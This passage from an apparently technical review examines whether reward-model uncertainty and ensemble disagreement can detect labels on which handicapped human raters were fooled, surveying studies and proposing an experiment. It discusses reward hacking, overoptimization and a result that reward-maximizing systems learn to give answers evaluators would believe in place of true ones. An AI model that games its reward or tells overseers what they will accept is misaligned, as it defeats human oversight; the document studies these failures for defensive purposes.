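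Activations can also reveal errors that nobody designed. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, trained a small network to predict from a weak labeler's activations whether its label was right. The network's AUROC was 0.92 on general-knowledge questions from datasets it hadn't trained on. The researchers then trained students on only the labels it rated most trustworthy, 98% of which were right. In six of eight cases, these students did at least as well as students trained on the same number of reference labels. But the network needed reference labels from a similar task, and it became less reliable when the format of the questions changed. It also can't be used with human raters, because developers can't read their activations.

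## What reward-model uncertainty measures when labels are wrong

With human raters, developers can instead measure how uncertain their reward model is about each comparison. If that uncertainty were highest where the labels are wrong, developers could set those labels aside or send them to an expert. Whether this works depends on what the reward model has learned to predict.

### A prediction about the rater

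Suppose a share p of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and the reward model gives A a probability q of being chosen. The model's average loss on this pair is the cross-entropy

loss = −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q).

The slope of this loss with respect to q is −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only when q = p. With enough comparisons and a flexible enough model, training therefore moves q toward p, the probability that a rater prefers A, and not toward the probability that A is better. (A Bradley–Terry model gives each answer a single score, so it can match p on every pair only if the raters' choices fit such scores.)

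Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, give a formula that connects the two probabilities. Let t be the probability that A is truly better, e_A the share of raters who wrongly choose B when A is better, and e_B the share who wrongly choose A when B is better. Then

p = (1 − e_A) · t + e_B · (1 − t).

If A is certainly better, t is 1 and p is the share of raters who label the pair correctly, whereas if B is certainly better, p is the share who label it incorrectly. A reward model that gives A a 95% chance may therefore have learned from a pair that 95% of raters labeled correctly or from one that 95% labeled incorrectly.

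The usual test of a model's probabilities doesn't separate these cases either. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, checked the calibration of reward models for text summaries by comparing the predicted probabilities with people's choices. A model passes this test if people make the choices it predicts with 90% confidence about 90% of the time, whether or not those choices are right.

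### Aleatoric and epistemic parts

Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is. For a choice between two answers, it is

h(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q),

which is 0 bits when the prediction is certain and 1 bit when it is 50%. To split it into parts, researchers train M reward models and compare the entropy of their average prediction, q̄, with the average of their separate entropies:

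h(q̄) = (1/M) Σ h(q_m) + [h(q̄) − (1/M) Σ h(q_m)].

The left side is the total uncertainty, the average on the right is the aleatoric part, and the difference in brackets is the epistemic part. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes the epistemic part as an approximation of mutual information, which here means how much we would learn about the label from knowing the right model parameters.

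| Ensemble's predictions for A | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models give 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Half give 95%, half give 5% | 1 bit | 0.29 bits | 0.71 bits |
| All models give 95% | 0.29 bits | 0.29 bits | 0 |

As handicapped labels accumulate, all the models approach the same p, and the epistemic part shrinks toward zero. The aleatoric part approaches h(p), which depends only on how evenly raters split. In the software-installation example from Lang and colleagues, raters who compare two identical logs choose each half the time, so the aleatoric part stays at 1 bit. When 88% of raters prefer a hidden failure to a logged one, the aleatoric part settles at 0.53 bits, the same value as if 88% had chosen the better outcome. If a misleading view fools every rater, both parts fall to zero.

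Some researchers doubt that this split works well in general. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) argues that the two quantities and their sum are all unsuitable for evaluating predictive uncertainty. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) shows that the two quantities can be poor estimates of what people use them to measure, though they are still useful for deciding which data to collect. Even a perfect split would not solve the problem with handicapped raters, because both parts describe uncertainty about the rater's choice.

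### A thousand comparisons

Suppose handicapped raters label 1,000 comparisons. In 700 clear pairs, what they see settles the question and they choose the better answer. In 200 guessed pairs, what they see is uninformative and half their guesses are wrong. In 100 misleading pairs, what they see points to the worse answer and they always choose it. A well-fitted reward model then makes these predictions:

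| Kind of pair | Comparisons | Wrong labels | Model's prediction | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 700 | 0 | Better answer, near 100% | Near 0 |
| Guessed | 200 | 100 | 50% each | 1 bit |
| Misleading | 100 | 100 | Worse answer, near 100% | Near 0 |

There are 200 wrong labels, so label accuracy is 80%. If a developer flags every comparison with high entropy, the flagged comparisons are the 200 guessed pairs. These include 100 of the 200 wrong labels and 100 correct ones, but none of the errors on misleading pairs.

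The AUROC compares the entropy of each of the 200 wrong labels with that of each of the 800 right ones, which makes 160,000 comparisons. A comparison counts as 1 if the wrong label has higher entropy, one half if they tie, and 0 if it has lower entropy. The 100 wrong guesses have higher entropy than the 700 clear labels, which adds 70,000. The wrong guesses tie with the 100 right guesses, and the 100 misled labels tie with the 700 clear ones, so these 80,000 ties add 40,000. The misled labels have lower entropy than the right guesses, which adds nothing. The AUROC is therefore 110,000 / 160,000, or about 0.69.

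This figure depends heavily on the mix of errors. Removing the 200 guessed pairs raises label accuracy to 87.5% but lowers the AUROC to 0.5 (chance level), because every remaining error is on a pair about which the model is certain. Removing only the 100 misleading pairs gives an AUROC of 0.94. A good score with raters who mostly guess is therefore little evidence that the method works with raters who are misled.

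The errors that entropy catches are also the less harmful ones. On guessed pairs, the wrong labels cancel the right ones, so the reward model learns a score gap of about zero and doesn't push the language model toward the worse answer. It does push the language model that way on misleading pairs, because it learns to score the worse answer higher. If a developer deletes the 200 flagged comparisons and retrains, label accuracy rises to 87.5%, but the new reward model still prefers the same 100 worse answers.

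### Three warning signals

A developer can compute three signals without reference labels: entropy, disagreement within an ensemble, and disagreement between the model's prediction and the label a rater gave.

| Signal | Errors it can find | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the model's prediction | Errors on pairs that divide raters | Errors that nearly all raters share; slips on clear pairs |
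| Disagreement within an ensemble | The model's own errors on unfamiliar pairs | Errors on familiar pairs |
| Disagreement between prediction and label | Slips and other labels that differ from what most raters would choose | Errors that most raters share |

**Entropy** describes a pair of answers, not an individual label. Suppose raters press the wrong button on 14 of the 700 clear pairs, and the model gives the better answer in each pair a 98% chance of being chosen. The entropy is then 0.14 bits for every pair, whether or not its label is wrong, so it can't identify the 14 wrong labels.

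Ensemble disagreement is useful only if the models differ enough. Gleave and Irving built their ensemble from copies of one pretrained language model, giving each copy a randomly initialized final layer and training it on a random half of the comparisons. They suspect that copies of one model remain too similar to reveal much uncertainty. Even a more varied ensemble would disagree about unfamiliar pairs whether their labels were right or wrong, and would agree about misleading pairs after training on enough of them.

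**Disagreement with the given label** finds the slips easily, because the model gives those 14 labels only a 2% chance. A method called confident learning uses this signal, flagging a label as suspicious if a model that didn't train on it gives it a low probability. *Improving Label Error Detection and Elimination with Uncertainty Quantification* (Jakubik, Vössing and colleagues, 2024) describes this method and adds better estimates of the model's uncertainty. Like the original, its version assumes that the chance of an error depends only on the true class, as when crows are mistaken for ravens. In preference data, the two classes are "the first answer is better" and "the second answer is better." If the order is random, the assumption implies that raters are equally likely to err on every pair, but handicapped raters err more on some pairs than on others.

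This signal can even flag the raters who were right instead of those who were fooled. Suppose the misleading pairs fool only 70% of raters, so 70 of those 100 labels are wrong. The model gives the wrong labels a 70% chance and the right ones 30%, which makes the right labels look more suspicious. A developer who "corrected" every label with less than a 50% chance would turn the 30 right labels into wrong ones. Entropy is 0.88 bits on these pairs, enough to separate them from the clear ones. Its AUROC over all 1,000 comparisons is 0.91, against 0.88 for disagreement with the given label, but it still doesn't show which answer is better.

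### When the reward model sees more than the rater

So far, the reward model has had no information that the raters lacked. Suppose instead that raters read an extract, v, while the reward model also receives the rest of the story, w. Since the raters never saw w, it can't affect their choices once v is known:

P(rater chooses A | v, w) = P(rater chooses A | v).

With unlimited data, the reward model learns to ignore the hidden text, and its predictions for the 1,000 comparisons are the same as before. Hüllermeier and Waegeman observe that extra features generally lower aleatoric uncertainty and raise epistemic uncertainty, because the model becomes harder to fit. Here, the extra text doesn't help predict what raters will choose, so it can't lower aleatoric uncertainty. It only gives the model more ways to fit a small dataset.

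With little data, that can be an advantage. A strong pretrained model may already represent which answer the story supports, and a few labels may be enough for it to learn to choose that answer. Its predictions would then contradict the raters' labels on misleading pairs, and those contradictions would reveal the errors that the other analysis missed. If only some members of an ensemble learned this rule, disagreement within the ensemble would also reveal those errors.

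In the 1,000 comparisons, a rule that always favors the better answer agrees with 80% of the labels. With its confidence fixed at 80%, the best fixed value, it loses an average of h(0.8), or 0.72 bits, per comparison. A rule that predicts the raters' labels loses 1 bit on each guessed pair and almost nothing on the others, for an average of 0.2 bits. The labels therefore favor the rule that predicts them by about 0.52 bits per comparison. Even if pretraining made the truthful rule a million times more plausible at the start, an advantage of about 20 bits, the labels would cancel that advantage after about 38 comparisons on average.

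Real training does not choose between two ready-made rules, and the rater's rule may be much harder to learn than this calculation assumes. Developers can also limit what the labels can change. In *Label Noise*, Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) used an image model pretrained without labels, kept its internal features fixed, and trained only a linear classifier on them. On a set of photographs where people had mislabeled 40% of the images, the classifier was still 95.7% accurate.

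That result is encouraging about human error, but not about errors that raters share. The labelers could see the pictures, and their mistakes were scattered enough that Zhu and colleagues estimate the most likely label was wrong for at most about 4% of the images. A handicap that misleads raters pushes them toward the same wrong label, which can then become the most likely one.

### What the labels cannot settle

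A better algorithm can't fully solve this problem. In the formula from Menon and colleagues, developers can learn p from the labels, but t, e_A and e_B are all unknown. If they knew both error rates, e_A and e_B, they could calculate t, provided the rates didn't add up to 1. Without the error rates, many combinations of t, e_A and e_B fit the same p.

Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, turn this into a formal limit. In a version of their construction, raters choose A in half of all comparisons of a certain kind, which could happen in two ways. A might be better in two thirds of the comparisons, with raters failing to choose it in a quarter of those (2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2). Or A might be better in only one third, with raters always choosing it then but also choosing it in a quarter of the remaining comparisons (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/2).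 The best answer is A in the first case and B in the second, but raters choose A equally often in both, so no number of labels can distinguish them.

Im and Grigas let the two error rates for any input add up to at most ρ, where ρ is below 1. They prove that for every learning method and every number of labels, there is some possible truth for which the method's expected error rate is at least ρ/16 above the lowest achievable. With ρ = 0.5, that is about 3 percentage points. The bound holds even if the answers for some inputs are certain. They conclude that learning the truth requires some clean labels or strong assumptions.

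Applied to the 1,000 comparisons, Zhu and colleagues' version of the limit means that no method can guarantee fewer than 150 errors from the labels alone. The labels carry no usable signal on the 100 misleading pairs, where the majority is wrong, or on the 200 guessed pairs, where there is no majority. Even a learner who knew which 300 pairs these were could only guess at random on them and would get about 150 wrong. Ordinary training makes about 200 errors, because it gets every misleading pair and about half of the guessed pairs wrong.

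The limit disappears if raters are more often right than wrong on every input. Menon and colleagues prove that if the chance of an error is also the same whichever answer is better, a method that learns to predict the noisy labels as well as possible will also learn the truth. It is reasonable to assume that careless raters are more often right than wrong on every input, but for handicapped raters this assumption excludes the misleading pairs, which they usually get wrong.

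Asking more raters about each pair can help, but only if their errors are independent. *InstanT* (2023) reproduces a proof that three informative noisy labels per input are enough to determine error rates that vary between inputs, but two are not. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023) gives the general requirement as 2C − 1 labels for C classes, or three for a choice between two answers. Raters who all read the same misleading abstract don't make independent errors, but giving them different extracts would make their errors less likely to coincide.

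Even when raters make independent errors, a developer can't tell from the labels alone whether the raters are mostly right or mostly wrong. Raters who are right 80% of the time produce the same labels as raters who are right 20% of the time would if the true answers were reversed. The developer therefore has to assume that raters are right more often than not.

### Where reference labels help

The alternative is to obtain some reference labels. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) describes uncertainty that no amount of data from the usual source can reduce but a single observation from elsewhere can remove. In its example, the standard epistemic measure stays high, so the developer at least has a warning. An ordinary reward model provides no such warning on misleading pairs, because it has no parameter for whether raters are right and its uncertainty therefore can't account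 for their being wrong.

It matters which cases the reference labels cover. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) study question-answering AI systems trained by an evaluator that rewards the answers it believes. They prove that if the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a learnable pattern, any system that earns the most reward under all conditions must give the answers the evaluator would believe, not the ones the system considers true. Even with perfect feedback during training, a system may still learn to do this if the evaluator would make mistakes on other cases. For example, an engineer may correctly label every program in a training set, but a model trained on those labels could learn to predict either whether code is correct or whether the engineer would call it correct. The two rules differ only on programs with bugs too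 subtle for the engineer to find.

Reference labels therefore need to include cases where raters fail, and the reward model's entropy is a poor way to find them. If a developer sends an expert the most uncertain of the 1,000 comparisons first, the first 200 will all be guessed pairs. A random sample of 30 from the 800 confident comparisons has about a 98% chance of including at least one misleading pair (1 − (7/8)³⁰) and includes about four on average.

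## Tests of whether uncertainty finds the wrong labels

The thousand-comparison example predicts that a reward model's uncertainty will pick out the comparisons on which handicapped raters guessed and miss those on which they were misled. To test this directly, researchers would have to collect labels from deliberately handicapped people, train a reward model on them, estimate its uncertainty about each comparison, and use reference labels to see which of the raters' labels were wrong. No published study appears to have done all of this. The nearest ones use a model or ordinary raters in place of handicapped people, or they measure something other than how well a signal finds wrong labels. (The comparison of uncertainty methods in *RewardUQ*, for instance, used ordinary preference labels.)

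### Ensembles with too little data

In 2022, Gleave and Irving tested whether the members of an ensemble disagree most on the comparisons where the ensemble is furthest off. They trained one reward model on a full set of human comparisons between text summaries and treated it as an oracle. Then they drew new labels from its predictions, so that a summary with a 70% chance of being preferred won about 70% of the time. They trained an ensemble on some of these labels. Because they knew the oracle's probabilities, they could measure the ensemble's error on each comparison and check it against how much the members disagreed.

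Disagreement among the reward models was only weakly related to error. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that disagreement put the comparisons in exact order of error, and 0 would mean no relationship. The correlation was 0.25 with three reward models and at most 0.36 with 42, which explains about 13% of the variation. In a separate test with people's labels, training on the 4,096 comparisons with the most disagreement worked no better than training on 4,096 chosen at random.

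This experiment didn't deliberately handicap any raters. The ensemble's errors came from too little training data, which is the one kind of error that disagreement among its members ought to detect, so the poor result is discouraging. The test also couldn't reveal errors that most people share, because the oracle was trained on human labels and those errors would have counted as the truth.

### Ensembles trained on wrong labels

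Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, added wrong labels. They repeated the design of Gao and colleagues with a gold reward model of 7 billion parameters and mislabeled 25% of the comparisons, to match how often human annotators disagree. They trained five smaller reward models on identical data with different random seeds, and combined the scores in three ways:

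- the average of the five scores
- the lowest of the five scores
- the average minus λ times the variance of the scores, where λ sets the penalty for disagreement.

Suppose four models give an answer 3 points and the fifth mistakenly gives it 8. The average is 4, the lowest score is 3, and the variance is 4, so with λ = 0.5 the penalized score is 2. If all five models give a second answer 3.5, the first answer ranks higher by average, but the second ranks higher by lowest score and by penalized score. If all five mistakenly gave the first answer 5 points, it would rank higher by all three.

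With best-of-n sampling and noisy labels, all three rules raised the final gold score, by up to about 75% over a single reward model. The gold score still fell eventually under the plain average, but not under the other two rules. With reinforcement learning, preventing this fall with those two rules also required a small penalty for moving away from the original model. With a single reward model, it required a penalty 20 times larger, which lowered performance.

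This is good evidence that penalizing disagreement protects a language model from some of a reward model's mistakes. It doesn't show that disagreement finds wrong labels, because Coste and colleagues measured the quality of the chosen answers and didn't check which labels the models disagreed on. The label errors were also random, so different models could fit them differently, whereas all five models would learn a misconception that the raters shared.

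Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google found such shared errors with real human preferences in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, one for each combination of five pretraining seeds and five fine-tuning seeds. The models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test comparisons. Yet when two models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time on the summarization and helpfulness tasks. Ensembles worked better than single models, and ensembles whose members differed in pretraining worked better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. This supports Gleave and Irving's suspicion that copies of one pretrained model are too similar.

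Even the more varied ensembles made errors that disagreement between their reward models could not reveal. Assistants trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats, and summaries became too long when the reward was for quality and too short when it was for factual accuracy. In one example, every reward model gave a good score to a wordy reply that didn't answer the question. Eisenstein and colleagues did not handicap the raters or trace these errors to particular wrong labels.

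Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that this limit applies to any group of automated judges. Let each of J judges give an answer its true quality plus an error c that all the judges share and an independent error u of its own. Then

variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J.

The shared error doesn't appear in the second formula. With four judges and Var(u) = 1, expected disagreement is 0.75 whether or not they share an error. The variance of the average score's error is 0.25 without a shared error and 1.25 if Var(c) = 1. We can't determine from the scores alone which case we are in, because adding some amount to an answer's true quality and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves all the scores unchanged. In tests with real models, four judges reduced error only about as much as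 1.5 independent ones would have.

Afrin and Shihab also compared ways of combining five judges on grade-school math problems, where the right answer is known. Five judges together chose right answers 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did. A rule that penalized disagreement did no better than the plain average, within the margin of error. But the model that wrote the answers was right only 3% of the time, so the test could have missed a modest benefit.

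Another of their results is that if researchers treat the scores of one "gold" reward model as the truth, that model's random errors look exactly like an error shared by all the judges. A second source of truth fixes this if its errors are independent of the first's. The two models they tried as sources of truth ranked answers somewhat similarly on math problems (a correlation of 0.42) but tended toward opposite rankings on open-ended prompts (−0.21). Unit tests or careful readers are therefore a much better reference than another reward model for finding wrong labels.

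### Confidence checked against people's choices

Some studies of confidence used real raters but had no independent truth. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labels that raters had marked as low-confidence were less useful than the others, but leaving them out still generally made the reward model less accurate. Discarding labels can therefore hurt even when the signal correctly picks out worse ones. The raters agreed with the researchers on 77% of one set of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with each other on 73%, so the task had no sharp line between right and wrong labels.

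A reward model's confidence predicts what people choose. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) checked several reward models against human annotations in six preference datasets and found close agreement on the comparisons where the models were most certain. Like the calibration test, this doesn't show whether the annotators' choices were right.

Some papers assume, without testing it, that uncertainty is higher where labels are wrong. The method in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) acts more cautiously where an ensemble or the human annotators disagree. It assumes that a function of this uncertainty limits the size of any error in the reward. That assumption fails for errors that raters share.

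### Learning which labels to trust

The most successful detector so far is the small network, described earlier, that Uzunoğlu and colleagues call the trust function. It reads a weak labeler's last-layer activations at the final word piece of each answer and picks out the labels a student should train on. The handicap here is the weak labeler's lower capability.

The network's AUROC was 0.92 on general-knowledge questions, 0.83 to 0.84 in the main tests on mathematics, and 0.91 to 0.93 on chess puzzles. These scores are far higher than any reward-model ensemble has achieved. Unlike the failed probe of Wen and colleagues, this network was trained on examples of right and wrong answers.

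The general-knowledge average combines very different results. With either of two weak models, the AUROC was at least 0.996 on the ARC and OpenBookQA science questions, but between 0.69 and 0.85 on the other two datasets, SciQ and SocialIQA. The network's training data included about 100,000 questions from MMLU, whose large training file includes questions from older datasets such as ARC and OpenBookQA. The network may therefore have seen some of those questions before. If so, the lower figures are a better guide to how it handles new ones.

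To see what the filter was worth, Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained students on equal numbers of labels chosen in different ways. They measured recovery, the share of the improvement from reference labels that a student still gained from weak ones:

recovery = (student − untrained student) / (student trained on reference labels − untrained student).

| How the researchers chose the weak labels | Recovery, OLMo2-13B student | Recovery, Qwen3-14B student |
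|---|---|---|
| At random | 12% | 87% |
| Weak model's confidence | 18% | 83% |
| Weak model's confidence after five worked examples | 55% | 93% |
| Agreement between two weak models | 39% | 75% |
| Scores from an outside reward model | 62% | 88% |
| Trust function | 96% | 101% |

The strongest evidence for the trust function comes from the OLMo2 student. Its weak supervisor was right only 43% of the time, and choosing its labels by confidence barely helped. With the Qwen3 student, random labels recovered 87%, and choosing labels by confidence or by agreement between two models made the result worse. Whether agreement is useful therefore depends on which models agree, as the theory of shared errors would suggest.

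Recovery is also a harsher measure than PGR, because its baseline is the untrained student's score instead of the weak supervisor's. The OLMo2 student scored 73.8% before any training and 81.2% after training on reference labels. Training on random weak labels brought it to 74.7%, which is a recovery of 12% but a PGR of 83%. With the trust function it reached 80.9%, still significantly below the result with reference labels.

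Finding wrong labels doesn't guarantee a better student. On chess puzzles, the OLMo2 supervisor found the best move only 28.5% of the time, but 93% of the labels that the trust function kept were right. Even so, the 13-billion-parameter student's accuracy rose only from 38.3% with random labels to 41.5% with trusted ones. With reference labels, it reached 54.5%. One likely reason is that the trust function discards difficult items along with wrong labels. The puzzles it kept for a Qwen3 supervisor were easier than average.

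Some apparent mistakes in chess were errors in the reference labels. The researchers used the chess engine Stockfish to check moves that the network rated as likely correct but the dataset marked as wrong, and many were stronger than the dataset's answer.

The main drawback is that training the network requires reference labels. In one chess test, the network's AUROC was 0.76 after training on 100 labeled examples, 0.84 after 1,000 and 0.96 after 50,000. A network trained on chess had an AUROC of only 0.56 on multiple-choice questions.

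A developer also has to decide how many labels to keep. Uzunoğlu and colleagues suggest checking a small sample from the new task. If n of the checked labels score above some threshold and a share r of them are wrong, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true share of wrong labels above that threshold is at most

r + √(log(1/δ) / 2n).

Suppose 400 checked labels score above the threshold and 5% of them are wrong. With δ = 0.05, we can be 95% confident that no more than about 11% of all labels above the threshold are wrong. In the researchers' own example, a limit of 10% meant keeping only 16% of the labels. (The formula applies to one threshold chosen in advance, and trying many thresholds weakens the guarantee.)

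### Overruling the labeler

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) instead trains a classifier to predict whether the strong student will answer a question correctly. If the predicted chance is above 80%, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise, it trains on the weak label, adjusted slightly toward the labels of similar questions. The handicap is again lower capability, and the classifier again needs reference labels, which came from ARC.

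On yes-or-no questions, this amounts to a test for wrong labels, because a weak label that differs from a correct student answer must be wrong. With GPT-2 as supervisor and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model as student, PGR was higher than with plain training on all three datasets, and higher than with the confidence loss, which overrules labels without using a learned classifier.

| Training method | SciQ (science) | BoolQ (reading) | CosmosQA (common sense) |
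|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 46% | 4% | 21% |
| Confidence loss | 61% | −11% | 27% |
| Selective training | 65% | 15% | 35% |

The classifier produced only part of the improvement. With a stronger supervisor, the adjustment toward similar questions alone raised PGR on SciQ from 45% to 63%, and adding the classifier raised it to 71%. On CosmosQA, the adjustment alone made no difference, but the full method raised PGR from 21% to 45%.

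After training on ARC, the classifier separated the student's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.89 on SciQ, but it did no better than chance (0.48) on grade-school math problems. The trust function has the same weakness. Both figures are for the student's answers, not the supervisor's labels, so we can't use them to determine how many wrong labels the method found.

### Sending uncertain items to people

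The closest test with human raters is *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025), although its raters were not handicapped. Workers from the recruitment site Prolific and an AI system judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Gemini were accurate. More careful human raters supplied the reference labels. The Prolific workers could search the web. The AI system also searched the web, and it judged each sentence 50 times. Its confidence was the share of valid attempts that gave the most common verdict.

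The AI system was right 87.7% of the time, and a majority vote of the workers was right 80.6% of the time. On the 280 sentences where the AI system's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the workers. When the researchers used the workers' verdict on those sentences and the AI system's on the rest, overall accuracy rose to 89.3%.

We calculate from these figures that the AI system made about 236 mistakes, about 111 of them among the 280 low-confidence sentences. Checking those sentences, 15% of the total, would therefore catch about 47% of the mistakes. The other 125 or so were on sentences where the system was more confident. The researchers chose the 62% threshold partly because it gave the best combined accuracy on these same sentences, so it might do slightly worse on new ones.

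On the remaining 1,638 sentences, the AI system was right about 92% of the time and the workers' majority about 82%, so when exactly one of them was right, it was the AI system in at least about 70% of cases. Confident disagreement from the AI system was therefore a useful sign that the workers' label was wrong. Because the AI system had searched for its own evidence, it was less likely to repeat the workers' mistakes than a reward model trained on their labels.

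Combined accuracy rose to 91.3% when workers saw the search results and quotations the AI system had found, but they relied on the system too much when they saw its verdict and confidence. The evidence also stopped helping as workers gained practice. A study of handicapped raters would therefore do better to record the AI system's confidence without showing it to the raters.

### The missing experiment

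None of these studies combines deliberately handicapped human raters, a reward model trained on their labels, and correct labels known independently of the raters. The following design is one way to combine them.

**Task and reference labels.** Raters choose between the right answer and a wrong one to questions about QuALITY stories. Untimed readers have already answered these questions. A second version could use programs, with unit tests as the reference. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) describes suitable material, with 32 responses to each prompt from the same language model and an automatic check of whether each response is correct. Stories or problems used in training must not appear in the test.

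The raters' handicap is that they have three minutes and see only an extract. For 60% of the pairs, the extract contains the passage that settles the question. The researchers randomly assign each remaining pair to an uninformative or a misleading condition. An uninformative extract has nothing to do with the question, while a misleading one consists of genuine passages chosen to support the wrong answer. The researchers should first pilot the misleading extracts and keep those that lead people to the wrong answer about as consistently as the decisive passages lead them to the right one. Otherwise, raters will be more divided on the misleading pairs, and the researchers could find those pairs by entropy for that reason alone.

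**Sample.** In each condition, one rater labels each of 5,000 training pairs, and five raters label each of 500 test pairs to show whether different raters make the same error. That makes 15,000 judgments, or 750 hours of rating, which is realistic because Jain and colleagues recruited people for 800 hours in their first experiment alone.

**Reward models.** The researchers train a separate ensemble for each condition, whose members differ in pretraining. One version of each ensemble reads the rater's extract, and another reads the whole story. Other copies train on reference labels for the same pairs, to show what the models could have learned. The researchers should measure disagreement on the difference between the two answers' scores, because members can disagree about each score while agreeing about which answer is better. In *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*,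 Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024) trained ten reward models identically. On reasoning questions, the variance across models averaged 4.71 for a single answer's score and 0.09 for the difference.

**Signals.** The experiment should compare these signals on the same test labels:

- the entropy of the reward model's prediction
- disagreement within the ensemble
- disagreement between the prediction and the rater's label
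- the rater's stated confidence and response time
- confident contradiction by a stronger model that has read the story and never saw the raters' labels
- a learned filter that reads the reward model's activations and trains on 500 reference labels from other stories.

Response time is worth including because labels alone can't show why raters are divided. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) multiplies the true difference between two answers by a number for how much of it raters notice. In this model, 55% of raters choose the better answer whether the answers differ by 0.2 and raters notice all of it, or differ by 2 and raters notice a tenth of it. In a perceptual task, response times contained information about the size of the difference that was missing from single labels. Nobody has shown that this works for long texts, where a slow answer may only mean that a rater reads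 slowly.

Raters' choices can also be inconsistent across several answers to the same question. Suppose 55% of raters prefer A to B, 73% prefer B to C, and only 55% prefer A to C. With 100 comparisons of each pair, B wins 118 of its 200 comparisons and A wins 110, so a Bradley–Terry model ranks B above A although most raters preferred A to B. Xing found such inconsistencies in Chatbot Arena votes, and they were too large to be due to chance. These inconsistencies are a sign that a single score can't represent the choices, but they don't identify which labels are wrong. To look for such inconsistencies, the researchers would also need to have raters compare wrong answers with each other.

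The learned filter has an advantage because it uses 500 reference labels, so a fair comparison would give another reward model the same labels as extra training data. The researchers should also compare every signal with checking labels at random. If all the misleading extracts succeed, about 2,000 of the 5,000 training labels in that condition are wrong, so a random check of 500 would correct about 200. A signal would be worth using only if checking the 500 labels it flags corrected clearly more than 200, and if a reward model retrained on the corrected labels chose the right answer more often.

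The researchers should report the AUROC separately for each condition. If raters always follow a decisive passage and guess without one, a well-fitted reward model's entropy should have an AUROC of about 0.88 in the uninformative condition. If every misleading extract fools the raters, the AUROC should be 0.5 in the misleading condition. With 200 wrong labels and 300 right ones, the margin of error around 0.5 is about ±0.05, so a true value of 0.65 would be easy to distinguish from chance.

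If a reward model that had seen no reference labels reached a value that high in the misleading condition, it would be strong evidence that uncertainty can find errors that raters share. If the value were that high only when the model read the whole story, pretraining would probably have taught the model enough to contradict the raters' labels. If only the learned filter or the independent stronger model beat chance, developers would need reference labels or a judge they already had reason to trust.

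## How closely handicapped raters resemble people judging superhuman systems

If researchers ran the missing experiment and found a signal that identified the labels on which raters had been fooled, developers would want to use it on systems that surpass every available rater, where nobody can supply reference labels. Much of the evidence comes from weakened models, so for the signal to work there, those models would have to make roughly the same mistakes as people. People who lack a page or an extra ten minutes would also have to make roughly the same mistakes as people judging work that is beyond them.

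### People and models judging the same debates

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave people and models the same kind of debate to judge. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as supersonic airliners and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement, in three turns of up to 100 words. Judges chose a statement before the debate and again after it. The researchers withheld no text from the judges, whose only disadvantage was not knowing the subject or being wrong about it. The study analyzed 507 decisions by people and more than 75,000 by models.

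| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. People gained 16 points, going from 38 right answers out of 92 before the debate to 53 after it. But the margin of error on their final accuracy is about ten points, so it was not clearly better than chance. They had also started unusually low, since people in the other conditions began at 50% to 52%. People in a separate condition did rise from 52% to 63% after reading a debate, although that gain was not significant after correction for multiple tests. When a single expert argued for one assigned answer, people became more confident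 but no more accurate.

Unlike the people, most of the models could already answer the questions correctly, probably from their training data, so a debate could add little and might lead them to change correct answers. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. That would explain why the model judges in Khan and colleagues' experiments, which couldn't see the story and started near chance, improved so much. If so, a capable model without the text may imitate an uninformed person better than a smaller model with it.

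To create mistaken judges, the researchers wrote a false general belief into some models' instructions, for example that supersonic airliners never existed. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the right statement 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% after it. GPT-5.2 fell from 16.7% to 5.6%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. When the instructions contained the true belief instead, Claude was right 91.4% of the time. Its average over both sets of instructions was 52%, about the same as most of the human groups before debate, but its accuracy with each set was far from that average.

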